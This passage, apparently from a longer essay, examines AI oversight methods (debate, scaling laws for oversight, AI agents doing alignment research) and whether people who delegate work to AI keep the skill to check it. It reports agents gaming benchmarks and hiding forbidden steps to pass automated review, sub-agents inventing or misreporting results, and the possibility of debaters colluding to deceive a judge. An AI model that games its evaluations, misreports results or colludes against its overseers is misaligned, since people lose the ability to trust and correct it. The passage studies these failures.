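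Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because nobody had trained their judges to judge debates. Later work has not settled the matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after they read a debate. Chance alone would produce a gain that large only about 3% of the time. But those percentages could come from as few as 92 judgements, and people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but its own statistical test (p = 1.0) does not support that claim.

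Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI systems to do the judging, but the paper's results suggest that weaker systems may not benefit from debate as people do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents a more hopeful view. It uses debate to produce the rewards used to train a stronger model. This is closer to debate's intended purpose than helping someone answer a quiz, because mistakes in the rewards affect how the model later behaves.

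The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank the main methods of overseeing AI agents in practice. That description understates the experimental evidence, but nearly all the experiments used questions with two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. A carmaker choosing a dashboard seldom faces a question like that.

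### How far behind the judge can fall

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in some contest and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

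Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one contest in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's general ability does not translate directly into skill at overseeing or at getting past an overseer. To measure the relationship, Engels and colleagues had many models play each role against each other and compared their ratings in the contest with their general ratings, which come from a website where people vote on models' answers. In debates on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. That is encouraging because it means a more capable judge can get better results however capable the debaters become. On another set of questions, however, more capable models were hardly better judges.

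They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability. In debate, the estimate is 51.7%, slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them, it is 13.5%.

These estimates already account for one way of narrowing the gap, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system that people are worried about. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. A carmaker would have a similar problem if it hired one inspector to choose a second, who then chose a third.

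The figures are rough estimates for simple games. They depend on straight lines fitted to a limited set of models, and on models instructed to play a role. But they suggest that a method that works when the gap in ability is small may be almost useless when the gap is large, so we cannot assume that the early successes will continue.

### When benchmarks do the judging

By 2026, AI systems were doing some alignment research, as Leike had proposed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic and its fellows programme in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training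 method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Who judged all this work? For the most part, no person did. People chose three to five benchmarks for each problem, and on each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

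Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that scored 0.9 on two benchmarks and zero on the third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped the agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others.

The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, disqualified methods that damaged a model's general ability, and ran conversations in which an AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. On all ten problems, the top method improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Similarly, work that passes a buyer's only acceptance test may fail others.

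Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

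The agents also broke the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, or about 38. Some resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. Others hid a forbidden step, such as the use of benchmark data, so that the method would pass an automatic review. The researchers excluded these runs, but the count includes only the violations they detected. The reviewer that read the agents' code was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

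Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these problems with harder tasks, on which flawed human judgement could let an AI researcher's errors pass. Their results are encouraging for work that people can decide in advance how to measure, but are much weaker evidence about work whose quality somebody has to recognise when it arrives.

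### When people who have done the work do the judging

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work of that harder kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. They gave each question to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, along with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' write-ups as they would conference submissions.

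The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, and the graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data, gave them up within hours, and wrote papers reporting that nothing worked. One grader called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success, then concluded that none could exist.

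AI reviewers noticed many of these problems. The agents had to send their drafts to a reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its last reviews contained many of the graders' objections. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the graders thought hopeless. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

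The study does not test whether only people who have done such research can judge it, because Kirgis and colleagues did not ask anyone without this experience to grade the papers. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have rejected them for that reason. The study also does not show how reliable the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

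The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. They published the reviews so that others could check them. When they repeated one of the two tasks with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults.

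Practical experience clearly helped the graders explain in detail why the papers failed and which faults mattered most. The reviewing agent was weakest at this. The study covers only two papers because the grading took a lot of expert time. An organisation with thousands of AI-written papers to judge could not check many of them this way.

### Where the firm and the AI overseer differ

In both cases the worker knows more than the judge, and the work tends to drift towards whatever the judge rewards. A brake supplier that knows the carmaker's tests can tune its brakes to pass them, and some agents in Anthropic's experiment did much the same with their benchmarks. The pressure to satisfy the judge is probably stronger on an AI model, because training can adjust it in response to a huge number of verdicts, while a supplier may win or lose only a few contracts a year.

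A supplier also has reasons to do good work even when the buyer never checks it. If its brakes are bad, it can damage its reputation, lose the next contract to a rival and be sued. An AI model faces none of these consequences, although the company that sells it may. Debate is meant to provide the missing rival. But a rival brake supplier has its own engineers and wants the contract, whereas two debaters may be copies of one model. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

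In other ways, someone overseeing an AI system is better off than the firm. People can copy an AI system and run it again from the same starting point. Bowman's participants wiped the model's memory of a conversation and asked the question again, which a carmaker cannot do with a supplier's engineer who has already committed himself in a meeting. Kirgis and colleagues could read complete logs of what their agents had done, while few suppliers would let a customer read everything their engineers wrote. In the logs they found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, all of which the main agent had caught before the final draft. Repeating a question exposes only mistakes that change from one run to the next, though. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again makes that answer look more reliable.

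People can also examine a model more directly. Saunders and colleagues asked their models whether an answer contained a flaw, and did not rely on the written reply. They read the probabilities that the model gave to the words "yes" and "no", and calculated

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

They could then compare this score with the criticisms that the model wrote. They found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between detecting a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. An overseer can therefore use the score to get a warning that is missing from the model's written criticisms. A carmaker would value a similar measure of a supplier's unstated doubts about a bracket. But the score doesn't show what is wrong, so the overseer is in the same position as the airline pilots who noticed that an instrument was wrong but could not work out which one.

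The helpers available to someone overseeing AI are less independent than a firm's. A carmaker can hire an inspector who trained elsewhere and has never met the supplier. An AI critic may come from the same developer as the system it checks, or be the same model. Goldman's argument about second opinions implies that a critic's value depends on whether it notices flaws that everyone else has missed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a critic catches 80% of the bugs that people plant in programs. Half of the system's own bugs come from misunderstandings that the critic shares, and it catches only 20% of those and 80% of the rest. It then catches 50% of the system's own bugs, and a test with planted bugs would not reveal the difference. None of these experiments measured how many errors a critic shares with the system it checks, so it is hard to know how far to trust the figures for AI-assisted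 judging.

The largest difference between a firm and people overseeing such AI systems is that the firm once had the skill. When a carmaker stops designing dashboards, it keeps old drawings, test results and some people who remember why the trim creaked. It can hire retired designers, or take back part of the work, as Fiat did when it designed one model in each segment itself. If no person has ever been able to do the work, there is no earlier skill to keep or recover, and people would have to learn to judge work they had never done. AI research had not reached that point in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, whose graders had answered the same questions themselves only months before. They were more like a carmaker's engineers in the first few years after it stops designing dashboards.

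## Whether people who hand work to AI can still check it

Many of the people who now check AI systems' work learned to do that work themselves. They may be able to check it well now but lose that ability as their knowledge fades, as Takeishi's engineer recalled happening to his colleagues. Researchers have started to look for this loss among people who hand work to AI. Most have tested whether these people can still do the work, because that is easier to measure than whether they can still judge it.

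### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. The doctor must tell harmful tissue from harmless, so a study of how well doctors find adenomas directly measures their judgment.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology), studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, by 19 doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least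 one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

The detection rate doesn't give the doctors' hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% did in both periods, the hit rate fell from 71% to 56%. But if the share fell from 40% to 31.5% in the later period, the hit rate stayed at 71%. The detection rate also omits false alarms.

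The patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything in an observational study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

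Some of the detailed results are also evidence against a general loss of skill. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even with the AI's help. The decline in examinations without AI was uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so if they missed more growths, the missed ones were probably less dangerous.

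If the decline is real, it may have more to do with attention than with knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Fiat's engineers, by contrast, needed more knowledge to write better specifications.

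The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If their judgement suffered, regular practice without the tool was not enough to protect it. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a skill by doing part of the work unaided, as Fiat did with one model in each segment. But Fiat's engineers worked on a whole car for years, whereas the doctors alternated between working with and without AI depending on the date.

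### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors find polyps after they stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

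| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after losing the AI than it had been at the start.

This null result is weaker evidence against the Polish finding than it seems. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which might be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. The inexperienced doctors examined their last patients about 17 months after their first, on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

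Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. It would be good news for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a month, but it would not help one that keeps using AI and relies on its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

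Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after the tool arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though over three years doctors could have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

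### Programmers who never learned the library

The endoscopists already had the skill, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what happens to people who use AI while they are still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could produce the complete answer on request.

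Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors, work out what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. The trial therefore measured both people's ability to do the work, by timing their programming, and something close to their ability to judge it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code so that syntax errors, which a programmer can easily correct with AI or a web search, would not affect the scores.

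The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little to gain from this result.

The gap was widest on finding errors. The programmers who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. A carmaker misses the same kind of lesson when its supplier hears a creak and works out the cause.

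How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers into six groups.

| What they used the AI for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A few questions at first, later all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly fixing or checking their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
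| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Writing code and explaining it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Explaining concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The first three groups average 33%. The last three average 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The highest group score also comes from only two people, so these results don't establish that programmers can delegate safely as long as they ask for explanations.

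The quiz followed within minutes, so the trial gives little evidence of what people would remember a year later. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject a mix of sound and flawed programs. The assistant was an older kind that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer systems that do whole tasks on their own, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

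In the first pilot study before the main trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. An employer that wants its engineers to practise without AI may find that hard to enforce.

### Other studies of learning with AI

Several other studies tested only whether people could do the work themselves, not whether they could check it. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker at puzzles from the start. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Skill grew more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI was replacing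 their practice, but not among users who had qualified for elite international contests. Shen and Tamkin also cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training. They could do data analysis with AI but not after it was taken away, so they had not learned the skill they lacked before.

Some results are more encouraging. In a 2023 experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, beginners who learned programming with an AI code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had it, including a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those who had studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on supervised tests without it, and kept most of that advantage for a week. *Experimental Evidence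 on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which appears to report the same trial, puts the advantage at roughly a quarter of what people gained from a study session without AI. These tests measured knowledge, which people need to judge work, but not how well they could judge it.

The overview's account of who benefited resembles Shen and Tamkin's. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mostly to people who had the AI explain concepts, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose how to use the AI in all these trials, so the same doubt applies to each. Still, asking for explanations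 probably makes some difference.

### Code review at one company

A company can also lose its ability to judge work because nobody has time to check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged (adopted). By April 2026 the company had reached its target, and by its own labels about 90% of pull requests came from AI. The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so most others have probably delegated less to AI.

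The study measured how much people reviewed and what happened to the code, but it did not test anyone's skill. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

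Percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, but the number that drew a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers grew too, so each commented on nearly as many as before. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. So individual reviewers seem to have kept up their practice, even though people at the company looked at a much smaller share of its code. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, while others may have barely looked at it.

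The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues found no sign that engineers were more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix.

The merge rate reveals very little about the quality of review. If ten of 100 changes are flawed, a reviewer who rejects nine of the flawed ones merges 91, and so does a reviewer who rejects nine sound ones and merges all ten flawed ones. Reversals are more informative because they happen after the code is in use, but they happen only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A program that gradually becomes harder to modify may never cause a reversal. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

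The AI may have written good code. If so, poor review would be hard to notice, just as a carmaker's poor judgement is hard to notice when its suppliers are good. The company would learn how good its reviewers still were only when the AI began making more mistakes or new kinds of mistakes.

He and colleagues cite research showing that review spreads knowledge among engineers as well as catching defects. An engineer who neither writes a change nor reads it learns nothing from it. About a third of the company's changes go in without any human reading them, so its engineers miss many of these small lessons, though nobody has yet measured the effect.

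### Reviewing as a skill of its own

A defender of delegation can object that these studies treat the ability to check work as a remnant of having done it, when people may instead learn to check by checking. Endoscopists, for example, learn to recognise adenomas by looking at many bowels. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates rose after about 140 supervised examinations, and the trainees went on to outperform their seniors. If reviewing code is like this, a programmer who reads AI-written code all day is getting plenty of practice at checking it.

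On this view, the Polish result is a warning about delegating judgement, because the AI was also looking for adenomas and the doctors had therefore handed over part of the judging. The company in He and colleagues' study delegated both the work and the judging, letting AI write most of the code and then review much of it. A company that let AI write the code but required people to review every change might keep its judgement, though it would work more slowly. At the company in the study, AI-written changes already took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to merging.

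AI can also help people learn to check its work, because it can explain that work as often as they ask. A carmaker's engineers rarely get this from a supplier, which has other customers and keeps some information secret. The programmers who had the AI write code and then questioned it about that code did very well on the quiz, though there were only a few of them. Relying on these explanations is risky because they come from the system whose work is being checked. In the experiments with science-fiction stories, judges who relied on one adviser did worse as the adviser became more persuasive. A reviewer would be safer asking a second system, or running the code to see whether the explanation is correct.

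Training with AI may also work when the AI did not produce what people are checking. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and concluded that learning with AI detection improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The sample is very small, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting gain for its inexperienced doctors. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how doctors should acquire and maintain the competence to use these tools. The curriculum is based on expert agreement, which does not show whether the training works.

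Practice teaches people little unless they find out when they were wrong. An endoscopist who removes a growth gets a laboratory report on it, but usually hears nothing about the growths she missed. A programmer who approves a flawed change may not hear of it for months, if ever. AI could supply some of the missing feedback by planting known flaws in real programs. It could then tell reviewers which flaws they missed and where they rejected code that was correct. Reviewers might get better at finding planted flaws than at finding the mistakes AI systems make by accident, so the exercises would need to include real mistakes too.

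The same exercises could test the defender's claim. A company could give them every few months to two groups of engineers, one that still writes some code and one that only reviews it, and compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates over several years. If the review-only group continued to do as well as the other, including on libraries that neither group had ever used by hand, people would not need to keep doing the work to judge it.
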